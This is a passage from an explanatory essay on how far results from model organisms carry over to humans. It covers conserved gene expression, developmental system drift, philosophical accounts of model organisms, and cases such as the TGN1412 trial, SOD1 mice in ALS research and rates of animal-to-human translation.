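Whether expression varies more between organs or between species also depends on the gene. Breschi, Djebali and colleagues (2016), in *Gene-specific patterns of expression variation across organs and species*, analysed 6,283 genes in six organs of seven vertebrate species. On average, differences between organs accounted for 41% of the variation in a gene's expression and differences between species for 31%. Among the genes whose expression varied widely, 1,245 varied mainly between organs and 268 mainly between species. The 268 tend to do basic jobs that every cell needs. They are also older, since 19% have a single orthologue in both flies and roundworms, compared with 4% of the 1,245. Animals have thus kept some genes for a very long time while changing how strongly they express them.

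Genes whose expression varies mainly between organs are more often associated with human disease. Breschi and colleagues think that animal models should be particularly suitable for studying these genes, because their expression in a given organ, such as the liver, is similar across species.

In September 2026, Dou, Liao and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *Multi‐Layer Transcriptomic Comparison Across Human, Pig, and Mouse*, for which they collected more than 16,000 RNA samples from 15 tissues. They looked at which genes' activity rises and falls together from one sample to the next, which suggests that the cell regulates those genes together. In 12 of the 15 tissues, all except skin, kidney and pancreas, these patterns were more similar between humans and pigs than between humans and mice. Mice are slightly closer relatives of humans than pigs are, so relatedness alone would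 predict greater similarity between humans and mice. Regulation may have changed faster in the mouse's lineage, but the samples may also partly explain the result, because the method depends on differences between individuals and many laboratory mice are inbred.

Even for a single gene in a single tissue, whether the pig or the mouse is closer to humans can depend on the measure. *CRH* makes a hormone that starts the body's response to stress, and all three species express it mainly in the brain. Across all the genes in the study, the pattern of which genes rise and fall with *CRH* in humans was closer to the pig's pattern than to the mouse's (a correlation of 0.30 against 0.07). But when Dou and colleagues sorted genes into groups with similar activity, the human group containing *CRH* overlapped far more with the mouse's group than with the pig's (0.40 against 0.01).

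### Whether the same cell types exist

A tissue is a mixture of cell types, so two species could differ in a tissue's overall gene expression simply because they have the same cells in different proportions. Sequencing RNA from single cells avoids this problem. In 2019 Rebecca Hodge and colleagues at the Allen Institute sequenced RNA from individual cell nuclei in the middle temporal gyrus, a part of the human cortex. They sorted the cells into types by the genes they expressed and compared these types with those in the mouse cortex.

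Researchers could match most cell types in the human cortex to a counterpart in the mouse, which suggests that the cortex of their common ancestor already had many of them. But the matching cells differed in abundance, shape, gene expression and which layers of the cortex they occupied. Serotonin receptor genes were among those whose expression differed most. A neuroscientist can therefore use a mouse to infer which cell types a human cortex probably contains, but has less reason to expect a human cell to respond to serotonin as the matching mouse cell does.

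*Transcriptome analyses of mouse and human mammary cell subpopulations* shows that the same data can suggest either similarity or difference between species. When the researchers plotted their breast tissue samples by overall expression, human cells separated from mouse cells. After they subtracted the general difference between the species, cells of the same type grouped together. The differences between cell types were largely conserved, even though the amounts of RNA had changed. Dou and colleagues also found that samples from their three species grouped by tissue, after rescaling every gene within each species. Grouping in data adjusted this way is good evidence that relative patterns are conserved, but weak evidence about absolute amounts.

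### Same trait with a new mechanism, and same genes with a new organ

Two species can inherit a trait from a common ancestor and still produce it in different ways. In 2001 the biologists John True and Eric Haag named this developmental system drift. Natural selection acts on the trait, so the mechanism can change as long as the result stays the same. For example, one signal might control a step in development, and a second might begin to contribute to it. Once either signal is enough on its own, a lineage can lose the first without harm.

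The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* lays its eggs through an opening called the vulva. During development, a cell in the gonad releases a protein called LIN-3, which causes nearby skin cells to form the vulva. In another roundworm, *Pristionchus pacificus*, corresponding cells form the vulva, but the signals are Wnt proteins, which belong to a different family. Two species can therefore inherit the same organ from a common ancestor and still use different signals to form it.

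Something similar may happen among interacting proteins. Kachroo and colleagues simulated the evolution of two proteins that bind to each other. As long as selection preserved the binding, each protein usually stayed able to bind the ancestral form of its partner for a long time. Many lineages eventually lost this ability, although the modern pair still worked together. Dou and colleagues found a possible sign of drift in whole tissues. Genes that form one group in the human brain often belong to several groups in the pig or mouse, but the groups have broadly the same functions, such as communication between nerve cells. This evidence is indirect because the boundaries between groups depend partly on the software's settings.

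In the opposite case, called deep homology, distantly related species use the same inherited genes to build organs that evolved separately. The standard example is *Pax6*. Mutations that disable this gene cause similar eye defects in mice, humans and fruit flies. In 1995, researchers in Walter Gehring's laboratory in Basel activated the mouse gene in parts of fly larvae that do not normally form eyes, and the adult flies grew extra eyes there. These were fly eyes with many small facets, not single-lens mouse eyes.

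The common ancestor of flies and mice probably had simple light-sensitive cells and some version of *Pax6* that helped form them. Complex eyes evolved later and separately in the two lineages. *Pax6* still acts near the start of eye development in both, but the genes it acts on now build very different structures. People with only one working copy of *PAX6* are often born without most of the iris. Flies have no iris, so they can help researchers understand what *PAX6* does early in development but not how losing one working copy leads to this defect.

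Flies and humans have kept other such genes. The human gene *HOXB4* corresponds to the fly gene *Deformed*, which helps to form parts of the fly's head. Once active, *Deformed* keeps itself switched on. In 1990 William McGinnis and colleagues put the human gene into fly embryos and found that it could switch on *Deformed* in the same way. The two proteins can still control the same piece of DNA, even though they help to build different structures and humans have nothing like a fly's mouthparts.

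Developmental system drift and deep homology can lead biologists to opposite errors. With drift, they may be too quick to infer that an organ inherited by two species develops through the same mechanism in both. With deep homology, they may be too quick to infer that two organs are the same because the same gene controls them, or they may not look for shared genes when two organs are very different. The probability that two relatives match depends on how fast a trait changes, so it has to be calculated separately for the organ and for each part of the mechanism.

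### Choosing an organism one protein at a time

If conservation varies this much, the best organism for studying one human gene may be a poor choice for another. Researchers at Arcadia Science, a biotechnology company in California, have tried to make the choice systematically. Avasthi, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging evolution to identify novel organismal models of human biology*, compared human proteins with those of 63 other eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants, fungi and many single-celled organisms. Their method has four steps:

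1. They sort the proteins of all the species into families that descend from one ancestral gene, and infer a family tree for each. Of these families, 9,260 contain a human protein.
2. From each protein's sequence they calculate ten physical and chemical properties, such as its weight, its electric charge and how much of it is likely to coil into a helix.
3. They use the family tree to remove the similarity that relatives would be expected to have if these properties had changed at random over time.
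4. They combine the ten adjusted properties into a single distance between each protein and the most similar human one.

For some proteins, such as PTN4, which is active in nerve cells, the distance from the human version grew steadily with a species' evolutionary distance from humans, as a family tree would suggest. ARF3 was very similar to the human version in almost every species. For 3HIDH, a mitochondrial protein, more distant relatives tended to have versions more similar to the human one.

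To compare whole species, the team used the Elo rating system from chess. In each match, two species compete with proteins from the same family, and the one whose protein is closer to the human version wins. Every species starts at 1,500. Chimpanzees finished first with 1,618, but zebrafish came second with 1,615, ahead of every other primate and mammal in the study. Among single-celled algae, *Chlorella vulgaris* reached 1,564 and its relative *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* only 1,437. The fruit fly and the roundworm *C. elegans*, two of the most popular model organisms, scored slightly lower than the team expected from the number of gene families they share with humans.

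The team concludes that relatedness alone does not predict how similar a species' proteins are to human ones. This conclusion follows partly from the method, whose third step deliberately removes the similarity that relatedness predicts. By these ratings, a chimpanzee protein would outscore one from the lowest-rated species, a single-celled relative of animals, only about 76% of the time. Someone choosing an organism for an experiment would usually care about total similarity, whether or not the family tree predicts it. The scores are more useful for finding distant species in which a particular protein resembles the human version more than expected.

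Two proteins with a high score may still work differently. For example, a single amino acid determined whether a human proteasome part worked in yeast, but changing it would hardly affect any of the ten properties. Avasthi and colleagues do not try to separate conservation from convergence, since either could make a species useful for studying a human protein. The difference matters when inferring that the species also has the rest of the human mechanism, because a protein that became similar independently gives no reason to expect that.

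The company has begun to test its predictions in the laboratory. It chose *Chlamydomonas*, despite the alga's low overall rating, to study two genes linked to male infertility in humans, *SPEF2* and *DNALI1*. The alga swims with flagella, which are built much like the tail of a human sperm. The researchers ran a small drug screen on algae with mutations in these genes, looking for compounds that restored swimming, and they report that the effects of both genes are conserved.

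## How far one organism can represent others

*Chlamydomonas* may help researchers understand how human sperm swim, but nobody would use it to study the human liver. In *What's so special about model organisms?*, the philosophers Ankeny and Leonelli (2011) use two terms for such limits. An organism's representational scope is the range of other organisms to which researchers can apply results from it. Its representational target is the phenomenon they use it to study.

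An organism can represent many species (a wide scope) in the study of a single process (a narrow target). In the late 1600s Marcello Malpighi studied the lungs of frogs, which are simpler than those of mammals but have a similar appearance and basic structure. His target was respiration alone, but his scope included all mammals. A biologist who studies a platypus to learn about platypuses has a scope of only one species, but the target can include any part of its biology.

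Ankeny and Leonelli reserve the term "model organism" for species with both a wide scope and a wide target, though biologists often use it more loosely. Their examples include the roundworm *C. elegans*, which biologists have used to study everything from single genes to the nervous system. Sydney Brenner, Robert Horvitz, John Sulston and others identified genes that control programmed cell death in the worm, and researchers later found corresponding genes in humans. An organism's scope can also widen with new evidence. The fruit fly's did in 1983, when biologists discovered that the homeobox, a DNA sequence in some of its genes, occurs across the animal kingdom.

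### What gives an organism its scope

Ankeny and Leonelli's *Model Organisms* (2020) traces the wide scope of these species to their founders' assumption that evolution had conserved basic genes and processes. The founders of research on the worm and similar species had few DNA sequences to check this against. They also expected a small genome to be a compact version of a larger one, but biologists have since found that the amount of DNA in a genome does not correspond closely to how complex the organism is. Most of the founders did not choose a species for its place in the family tree, and the worm and the fly turned out to be outliers. Many of their genes differ considerably in sequence from the corresponding genes in mammals.

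Scope also depends on what Ankeny and Leonelli call a repertoire, which includes standardised strains, stock centres that distribute them, shared databases, steady funding and a community of researchers who exchange results and materials. The history of thale cress, *Arabidopsis thaliana*, shows how much a repertoire can matter. Friedrich Laibach began collecting natural variants of this small weed in the 1930s, and in the 1960s Gerald Röbbelen promoted it in a newsletter as the "botanical *Drosophila*". Few biologists took it up. Funders preferred crops, and the chemicals that produced mutants in other species worked poorly on thale cress.

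In 1986 researchers found they could easily make mutants of thale cress by spraying it with a bacterium that carried a chosen gene into the plant. Within about five years the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the European Union were all funding research on thale cress, and in 2000 it became the first plant with a fully sequenced genome. Botanists now treated it as the reference point for plants in general, although its ancestry had not changed.

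This history explains why botanists came to regard thale cress as representative, but not whether they were right. In a review of the book for the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, the biologist Jessica Bolker argues that results carry over to other species only if the organism's biology matches theirs, whatever researchers believe. Ankeny and Leonelli partly agree. They call an organism a "plausible" model if a community accepts it as a useful tool and it fits the community's existing questions, data and methods. They add that a community may accept a model before there is much evidence for it. Researchers may therefore apply their results to more species than they should. The shared databases in a repertoire can help to correct this, because they make it easier to look for a worm gene in mice and humans.

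### Exemplars, surrogates and Krogh organisms

The evidence researchers need also depends on what the organism stands in for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bolker's 2009 distinction between exemplars and surrogates. An exemplar represents a larger group, as the zebrafish often does for the embryonic development of vertebrates. A surrogate substitutes for a particular target, usually humans.

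A biologist who uses the zebrafish as an exemplar needs evidence that vertebrates in general share the process being studied, such as finding it in frogs, chickens and mice too. An occasional exception would not matter much. A surrogate has to respond to an intervention as its target would, at least in the respects relevant to the study, but it doesn't matter how other species respond. In tests of the statin compactin, the dog was a good surrogate for humans and the rat was a poor one, but this is not evidence that the dog is a typical mammal.

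Researchers who use surrogates often settle for similar symptoms and leave the cause open. Those who study schizophrenia, for example, may measure a trait such as poor working memory in several species without knowing how it relates to the underlying illness. Alcoholism is harder to model because mice given a choice between alcohol and water tend to avoid the alcohol. Researchers therefore set conditions for an acceptable animal model. The animal must drink alcohol voluntarily, reach a significant level in its blood, and be willing to work for the alcohol. It must also drink for the drug's effect, not for the taste or calories. A mouse that meets these conditions behaves somewhat like a human alcoholic, but researchers had to induce this behaviour, so the mouse did not inherit it from an ancestor it shares with humans. The brain mechanisms behind the behaviour may still be homologous, but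 showing this requires separate evidence.

Ankeny and Leonelli object that model organisms often serve as both exemplars and surrogates. The distinction is still useful for judging a particular inference, because an organism can succeed in one role and fail in the other. A species that is unusual for its group would be a poor exemplar, but it might be an excellent surrogate for a target that is unusual in the same way.

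Some researchers choose a species mainly because it makes one trait easy to study. The physiologist August Krogh wrote in 1929 that for many problems, some animal is the most convenient one to study. Krogh and Christian Bohr used the tortoise to study breathing because its windpipe divides high in the neck, which let them examine each lung separately. Sara Green and colleagues call such species Krogh organisms. Few of them have standard strains or lasting databases, and they are often convenient because of an extreme adaptation.

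An organism can be easy to study without being representative of others. Hodgkin and Huxley could generalise from the squid because its nerve fibre was unusual in thickness rather than mechanism, and because they had evidence from other species. When the mechanism itself is an extreme adaptation, the results may not apply to any other species. Researchers study the naked mole rat's resistance to cancer, for example, because humans lack it. They hope to learn why humans get cancer or how to prevent it, but they cannot assume that humans have the mole rat's protective mechanism.

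### What kind of stand-in an organism is

Philosophers disagree about what biologists are doing when they use a fly to learn about a human, and the answer affects how much a past success should count. If representational scope belongs to the whole organism, a discovery in flies that also holds in humans is a reason to expect other findings in flies to hold in humans too. If it doesn't, researchers have to establish the fly's scope separately for each mechanism.

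Ankeny and Leonelli think that a model organism represents other organisms in the way described by DEKI, an account by the philosophers Roman Frigg and James Nguyen. The name stands for denotation, exemplification, key and imputation. Suppose researchers test a drug on mice. The mice denote human patients, meaning that researchers use them to stand for patients. They exemplify a property that the experiment brings out, such as the dose that works. A key translates this into a property that humans might have, for example by scaling up the dose in proportion to body weight. The researchers then impute this property to humans, claiming that the scaled dose would work in them. That claim may be wrong, but the mice still represent humans, as an inaccurate map still represents a place.

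Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, accepts DEKI but finds Ankeny and Leonelli's version of the key too general. Their key, which he calls broad, covers background principles such as evolutionary conservation, how well the organism fits with other models, and how easy it is to study. A local key is a specific rule, such as the one for scaling the dose. He argues that researchers need the local key first, because without it they have made no definite claim for the broad key to support.

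Sartori's main example is how chromosomes fold inside a cell, which affects which genes are active. In vertebrates, the protein CTCF plays a major part in dividing chromosomes into folded regions. The fly's version occurs at only 28% of the boundaries between these regions, and other proteins are probably more important in flies. Sartori therefore proposes a local key that matches the fly's folding proteins to human ones by function, although the proteins themselves differ. With this key, researchers can infer from the fly that some set of proteins folds human chromosomes, but not which ones. The fly's scope therefore depends on how specific the claim is. Sartori concludes that model organisms do not, in general, have more representational power than other laboratory species.

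Levy and Currie deny that model organisms work like theoretical models, such as equations for predators and prey. A theorist builds such a model, knows what is in it and checks how well it matches the world. Biologists did not design the fly, and they rely on shared ancestry to connect it with other species. Levy and Currie therefore regard a model organism as a specimen, a typical member of a larger class. Sartori replies that the fly's protein folding is not typical of any class that includes humans. The fly may be typical in one respect and unusual in another, so biologists have to specify which feature and which class they mean. This objection counts against calling the fly a specimen without naming the class, but it does not refute the argument from descent, which Levy and Currie could apply to one feature at a time.

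The philosopher Marcel Weber sees model organisms mainly as instruments for finding causes through controlled experiments. He argues that each part of a theoretical model must have a definite meaning, as *F* stands for force in mechanics. A fly's parts, in his view, have no fixed meaning because researchers use flies for many purposes. Some of those purposes don't involve representation, such as developing chromosomal walking, a way to clone a DNA sequence when researchers know only where it lies on a chromosome. Other biologists can use such a technique in a species whose genes do something quite different, so a technique can apply much more widely than any discovery made with it. Sartori accepts this use but sees no conflict with representation, since scientists also use ordinary models for several purposes.

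Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda propose a compromise in *Representing with model organisms*. They compare an organism to the Phillips–Newlyn machine, a computer from the 1950s in which water flowing through pipes and tanks represented money moving through an economy. The machine needed a pump to run, but the pump represented nothing. They call the machine the carrier of a model, and think a fly is a carrier too. The model is only the part of the fly that researchers have picked out and interpreted, such as the process by which chromosomes exchange pieces, and it represents the corresponding process in another species, such as humans. The fly and the human can differ in other ways as long as these two processes are similar.

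Experiments with human genes in yeast support the view that scope has to be established for each mechanism. Most of the human genes tested from the cholesterol pathway worked in yeast, but none of those tested from three large protein complexes did, so no single scope for yeast fits both results. Ankeny and Leonelli could accept this, since they say that applying results to other species always needs empirical support, and that most researchers study one part of an organism at a time.

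But if researchers had to examine every mechanism in the target, they would be back in the extrapolator's circle. They can avoid this by relying on the organism's record with similar mechanisms. Sartori likewise counts a key's past success in one type of context as a reason to use it there again. The success of the cholesterol genes is a reason to expect another gene from the same pathway to work in yeast, but a much weaker reason to expect a gene from a large protein complex to work there.

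### How choosing and standardising organisms narrows scope

Biologists favoured model organisms that are small, breed quickly, have many offspring and tolerate life in a laboratory. The frog *Xenopus laevis* was useful for studying embryos, but geneticists found it difficult to use because it takes so long to mature. Mice and rats replaced the guinea pig in much research by the mid-1900s, partly because the guinea pig has long pregnancies and relatively few young. Yet the guinea pig was the better surrogate for humans in research on scurvy, and it helped researchers discover vitamin C. Humans and guinea pigs develop scurvy when their diet lacks the vitamin, whereas mice and rats make their own.

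In a 2019 paper, Levy and Currie wrote that scientists should obtain a specimen through an unbiased process, to reduce the risk of picking something unusual. Selecting species for rapid breeding could increase that risk. It may also favour species whose genes have changed a great deal, because a lineage with short generations copies its DNA from parent to offspring more often in a million years and so has more opportunities to change. Those changes would make it a poorer guide to its relatives. This could be one reason fly and worm genes often differ so much from mammalian ones. Some biologists now promote the cricket *Gryllus bimaculatus* because they consider its development more typical of insects than the fruit fly's.

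The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Bolker and Raff, among other biologists, for the related criticism that researchers who assume molecular processes are general pay too little attention to variation and to comparisons between species. Critics also fear that research on the standard species is crowding out research on others, but the evidence is mixed. Peirson and colleagues examined 817,239 publications and found that the share using model organisms fell from about 26–28% in the 1980s to 21–22% in the 2010s. However, Dietrich, Ankeny and Chen found that the share of papers in *Genetics* using other species had dropped sharply since 1960. By 2010 these were a quarter of the papers but accounted for three-quarters of the species diversity. Neither study measured whether researchers had become more careful about applying results from one species to another.

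Biologists keep selecting after they choose a species. They may discard strains that live longer or do poorly in the laboratory, and plants whose leaves have an unexpected shape. They also mate close relatives over many generations, until the animals in a strain are nearly identical genetically. This makes experiments easier to repeat, because a difference between two groups of mice is less likely to come from their genes. But studying more mice from one inbred strain, like drawing more balls from only one of Sober's urns, mainly gives a more precise answer about that strain.

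Laboratories also standardise the environment. They grow plants of one strain under the same light, temperature and nutrients everywhere, so that researchers can compare results from different countries. Ankeny and Leonelli call this "placelessness". They consider it the largest source of uniformity in model organism research, but admit that it makes the results harder to use in studies of how organisms vary with climate or soil.

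In her review, Bolker argues that this seriously restricts what model organisms are good for. If the scope of the results extends only to organisms that vary little, and the targets exclude anything that depends much on the environment, the results are of limited use for medicine, because humans vary a great deal in both their genes and how they live.

Ankeny and Leonelli say that researchers control variation without eliminating it. Fly geneticists, for example, work mainly with two strains, Canton-S and Oregon-R, but compare them with others. Even a standard strain gradually acquires new mutations. However, a few strains are a very small sample of a species, and comparing them under the same conditions does not show how they would respond to other conditions.

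A better reply is that researchers can standardise first and reintroduce variation later. Once they have found a mechanism under uniform conditions, they can test whether it works the same way in other strains and environments. Some medical researchers now expose laboratory mice to more microbes because overly clean conditions may contribute to drugs failing in humans. Neuroscientists have also begun to study animals in more natural settings. According to the encyclopedia, Nemati objects that these settings often depend on new equipment and procedures, which also affect the animals' behaviour.

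This reply works only for results that researchers do test again. If a finding comes from one strain in one kind of cage, the possibility of repeating it elsewhere does not show that it holds more widely. The need for such tests also depends on the mechanism. Uniform conditions should matter little for the genetic code, which is the same in wild and laboratory mice, but they could matter a great deal for how a mouse's immune system responds to a drug.

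## Why mouse results fail in humans despite shared genes and pathways

Most treatments that appear to help laboratory animals never reach patients, even though mice and humans share most of their genes. Common descent makes it likely that a receptor or enzyme found in mice also exists in humans. But a drug's effect on a patient also depends on which cells have that receptor or enzyme, which infections the patient has had and what caused the disease. Laboratory animals can differ from patients in any of these ways. Sometimes the apparent benefit in animals was also a false positive.

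### A shared receptor on different cells

The antibody TGN1412 made six volunteers dangerously ill in 2006, although it had been safe in macaques, monkeys that are much closer relatives of humans than mice are. It binds CD28, a receptor on T cells, the white blood cells that direct many immune responses. A T cell normally becomes active when its main receptor recognises a fragment of a microbe and CD28 supplies a second signal. TGN1412 is a "superagonist", meaning it can activate T cells through CD28 with very little signal from the main receptor.

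The German company TeGenero hoped to use the antibody TGN1412 against diseases in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue, such as rheumatoid arthritis. In rats, similar antibodies activated regulatory T cells, which restrain other immune cells, and relieved several such diseases. Macaques tolerated up to 50 milligrams of TGN1412 per kilogram of body weight, so TeGenero expected 0.1 milligrams per kilogram to be safe in humans (Tyrsin, Chuvpilo and colleagues, 2016).

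On 13 March 2006 six healthy men in London received that dose, and two others received a placebo. The doctors who treated the six described their reactions in Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Within an hour, the typical blood level of TNF-α, a protein that promotes inflammation, had risen from about 3 to 1,760 picograms per millilitre. Within eight hours the men had lost about 97% of their blood lymphocytes, which include T cells, whereas in animals the antibody had temporarily raised the number of these cells. The men's lungs and kidneys began to fail within 16 hours. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days. Regulators tested the same batch and found no contamination or dosing error.

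*Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports that CD28 sequenced from 25 macaques differed from the human receptor by only three amino acids, all in the short stretch that crosses the cell membrane. The antibody TGN1412 attached about equally well to T cells from monkeys and humans, but in the monkey cells it did not produce the rise in calcium that normally accompanies activation.

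The most likely explanation, found by Richard Stebbings's group, is that the human cells behind the reaction carry CD28 and their counterparts in macaques do not. These cells are effector memory T cells, which remain after an infection and can release large amounts of inflammatory proteins as soon as something activates them. TGN1412 could not activate them in the monkeys at any dose. An inference from common descent would have been right about the gene, the outer part of the protein and the binding of the drug, but wrong about which cells display the protein, because that depends on gene regulation.

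Tests on human cells could have revealed the danger without inferring from one species to another, but the standard test also missed it. Tyrsin and colleagues explain that T cells in the tissues constantly receive weak signals from neighbouring cells, and that CD28 superagonists work by amplifying these signals. T cells in a blood sample no longer receive them and hardly respond. Researchers can restore the response by first growing the cells packed closely together for two days.

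Using this improved test, a new owner of the antibody found that regulatory T cells respond to much lower doses than other T cells do. It then gave volunteers between a thousandth and a fourteenth of the 2006 dose. *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells to Low-Dose CD28 Superagonist* (Langenhorst, Tabares and colleagues, 2018), most of whose authors worked for the new owner, reports that the volunteers' inflammatory proteins stayed at normal levels, while a protein typical of regulatory T cells increased. The rat results were therefore a fair guide to the effects of low doses in humans, but not of higher ones.

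### The same genes in a different environment

Laboratory rodents failed to reveal the danger for a different reason. Langenhorst and colleagues note that even high doses of such antibodies don't make them ill, because animals kept in very clean conditions have few effector memory T cells, and their regulatory T cells keep these few under control. *Rapid Regulatory T-Cell Response Prevents Cytokine Storm in CD28 Superagonist Treated Mice* (Gogishvili, Langenhorst and colleagues, 2009) tested the role of the regulatory T cells by removing them before giving mice the antibody. These mice did release inflammatory proteins into their blood.

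Most laboratories keep mice free of a long list of known microbes so infections don't disturb experiments. In 2016 Lalit Beura and colleagues compared such mice with mice from pet shops, and *Leveraging mice with diverse microbial exposures for advances in osteoimmunology* gives their figures for one major class of T cell. In the clean mice, about 70% of these cells were naive, meaning they had never responded to a microbe, and about 5% were experienced. In the pet-shop mice, about 19% were naive and 47% were experienced. Adult humans resemble the pet-shop mice, while the clean mice resemble newborn babies.

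Researchers can give clean mice a more adult immune system by housing them with pet-shop mice, usually for 60 days. These "dirty" mice acquire more effector memory T cells, the type that caused the harm in 2006. *Embracing the heterogeneity of natural viruses in mouse studies* reports 153 different combinations of infections among hundreds of mice housed this way over three years. No single combination accounted for the change in the T cells, so broad exposure seems to matter more than any one microbe. The variety of infections also means that two dirty mice seldom have the same history, so researchers lose some of the uniformity for which they bred laboratory mice.

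In 2019 Stephan Rosshart and colleagues kept the genes constant and changed only the microbes. They transferred embryos of a standard laboratory strain into wild mice, which gave birth to "wildlings" with laboratory genes and the microbes of wild animals. They then tested two treatments that had looked promising in laboratory mice but failed in people. The first, a CD28 superagonist like TGN1412, increased the number of regulatory T cells in laboratory mice but caused an inflammatory response in wildlings. The second, which blocked TNF-α, saved laboratory mice from a lethal reaction to bacterial toxin but did not save wildlings, just as similar drugs had failed in patients with sepsis.

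This is strong evidence that some apparent differences between mice and humans are differences between clean and exposed animals. It also weakens another explanation for the rodents' tolerance of CD28 superagonists. *A non-conserved amino acid variant regulates differential signalling between human and mouse* attributes differences in CD28 signalling to an amino acid that differs between the two species. That amino acid may contribute, but wildlings also have the mouse version of CD28 and still reacted badly. However, Rosshart's group chose two failures that were already known, and two such cases can't show whether wildlings can predict failures in advance.

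Exposure to microbes does not make mice more like humans in every respect. In a 2026 study, *Diverse infection models demonstrate robust resistance of Mycobacterium tuberculosis to innate immunity*, researchers housed clean mice with pet-shop mice. The clean mice acquired more effector memory T cells in their lungs, but they controlled tuberculosis no better than before. Some microbes also infect only certain species. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, give the example of natalizumab, which works against multiple sclerosis in both animals and people. The animal studies missed a severe side effect because the virus that causes it does not occur in rodents.

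Animals inherit the ability to form memory T cells, but they acquire the cells themselves during their lives. Common ancestry is therefore a reason to expect mice and humans to respond similarly to similar infections, but not to expect a mouse that has had almost no infections to have the same immune system as a person who has had many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes more generally that extrapolating from shared ancestry is less straightforward when two organisms have different environmental histories.

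### A disease with a different cause

Researchers sometimes have to create a disease in mice because mice do not get it naturally. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, and most patients die within a few years. In 1993 researchers found that some families with ALS carry mutations in the gene *SOD1*. A year later another group produced mice with many copies of a mutated human *SOD1* gene. These mice become paralysed and die within a few months, and for many years they were the standard animal for testing ALS drugs.

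Only about 2% of people with ALS have a *SOD1* mutation. In nearly all the others, a different protein, TDP-43, forms clumps in the affected nerve cells. These clumps are usually absent in people whose disease comes from *SOD1*. So although mice with a *SOD1* mutation become paralyzed and lose nerve cells, the process that causes this is probably different from the one in most patients.

The antibiotic minocycline is a well-known example. Several groups reported that it helped *SOD1* mice live longer, but in a trial of 412 people with ALS, published by Paul Gordon and colleagues in 2007, patients who took minocycline declined faster than those who took a placebo. Ineichen and colleagues cite ALS as a field in which treatments that work in animals often fail in people.

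The same mice were more useful for developing tofersen, a drug that reduces the production of SOD1 protein. It extended the lives of rodents with the mutated human gene, and in 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for patients with *SOD1* mutations. In the main trial, tofersen lowered SOD1 protein and a marker of nerve damage, but it did not clearly slow the loss of muscle function over 28 weeks.

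These results suggest that the *SOD1* mouse is a better surrogate for the small group of ALS patients with *SOD1* mutations than for other patients. Mutated human *SOD1* kills nerve cells in both mice and humans, as expected if their nerve cells still share much of the machinery they inherited from a common ancestor. But to apply the results to other patients, researchers must also assume that different causes of ALS lead to the same process. Common ancestry between species can't support this assumption, because the assumption is about two forms of a disease within one species.

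Most mouse models of Alzheimer's disease carry human genes with mutations from rare families in which the disease begins early. These families account for less than 1% of patients. The mice accumulate plaques of the protein amyloid, but most lose few nerve cells and do not form the tangles of another protein, tau, that occur in patients' brains. They were a reasonable guide to whether an antibody can remove plaques but a poor guide to how much this helps a patient, since many drugs against amyloid improved memory in mice and failed in people. Lecanemab, which the FDA approved in 2023, removes plaques in people and slowed their decline by about 27% over 18 months.

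### One set of data, two conclusions

Researchers can also disagree about whether mice and humans respond alike. In 2013 Junhee Seok and colleagues compared gene activity in people with severe burns, injuries or exposure to bacterial toxin with gene activity in mice with corresponding conditions. According to *Inflammatory findings on species extrapolations*, they examined about 5,000 human genes involved in inflammation and found virtually no correlation with the responses of the matching mouse genes. They wrote in their paper's title that mouse models "poorly mimic" human inflammatory diseases. Keizo Takao and Tsuyoshi Miyakawa then analysed the same data and published a paper with nearly the same title, but with "greatly" in place of "poorly".

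The two groups differed mainly in which genes they counted. *Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs* explains that Seok's group started with genes whose activity changed in patients, whether or not it changed in mice. Takao and Miyakawa used only genes whose activity changed significantly in both species, which excluded every gene that responded in people but not in mice.

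Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 genes change in patients. In mice, 270 of these change in the same direction, 30 change in the opposite direction and 700 do not change. Another 600 genes change only in mice.

| Question | Genes counted | Same response in both species |
|---|---|---|
| Do genes that change in patients change the same way in mice? | 1,000 | 27% |
| Do genes that change in both species change in the same direction? | 300 | 90% |
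| Do genes that change in mice change the same way in patients? | 900 | 30% |

Seok's group asked roughly the question in the top row, and Takao and Miyakawa roughly the one in the middle row, so both answers can be correct. A high figure in the middle row would suggest that the two species have kept much of the same response where both respond at all. But researchers can't use that figure to predict what will happen in patients, because they need patient data to know which genes to count. This is the extrapolator's circle again. A researcher who has only mouse data needs the answer in the bottom row, which neither analysis was designed to provide.

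The comparison was also weak because the patients varied in their genes, whereas the mice came from a single inbred strain. *Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs* calls it questionable under either analysis. A third study, *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*, tried to avoid choosing individual genes by testing whether whole sets of genes that work together in inflammation became more or less active. It found moderate agreement between mice and humans overall, and much better agreement for some ways of making mice ill than for others. This is probably the most useful of the three results for planning an experiment, because it helps researchers choose a mouse model rather than judge all of them at once.

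### How often animal results carry over

Ineichen and colleagues estimated how often treatments tested in animals reach patients. They collected 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases and followed each treatment from its first animal study. The percentages in the table cover the 281 treatments whose first animal study was at least ten years old. A randomised trial assigns patients to a treatment or a comparison group by chance.

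| Disease group | Tested in any human study | Tested in a randomised trial | Approved | Agreement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All treatments | 50% | 40% | 5% | 0.86 |
| Heart and circulation, including stroke | 34% | 29% | 1% | 0.88 |
| Mental health | 50% | 31% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 100% | 62% | 15% | 0.67 |
| Cancer | 73% | 47% | 20% | 0.66 |

The 5% figure depends heavily on which treatments the reviews covered. Treatments for the heart and circulation, many of them for cardiac arrest or stroke, made up 166 of the 281. Without them, roughly one treatment in ten won approval. The other groups in the table have only 13 to 16 treatments each. Ineichen and colleagues also warn that researchers may be more likely to write such reviews about fields that have had some success, in which case the true rate would be lower.

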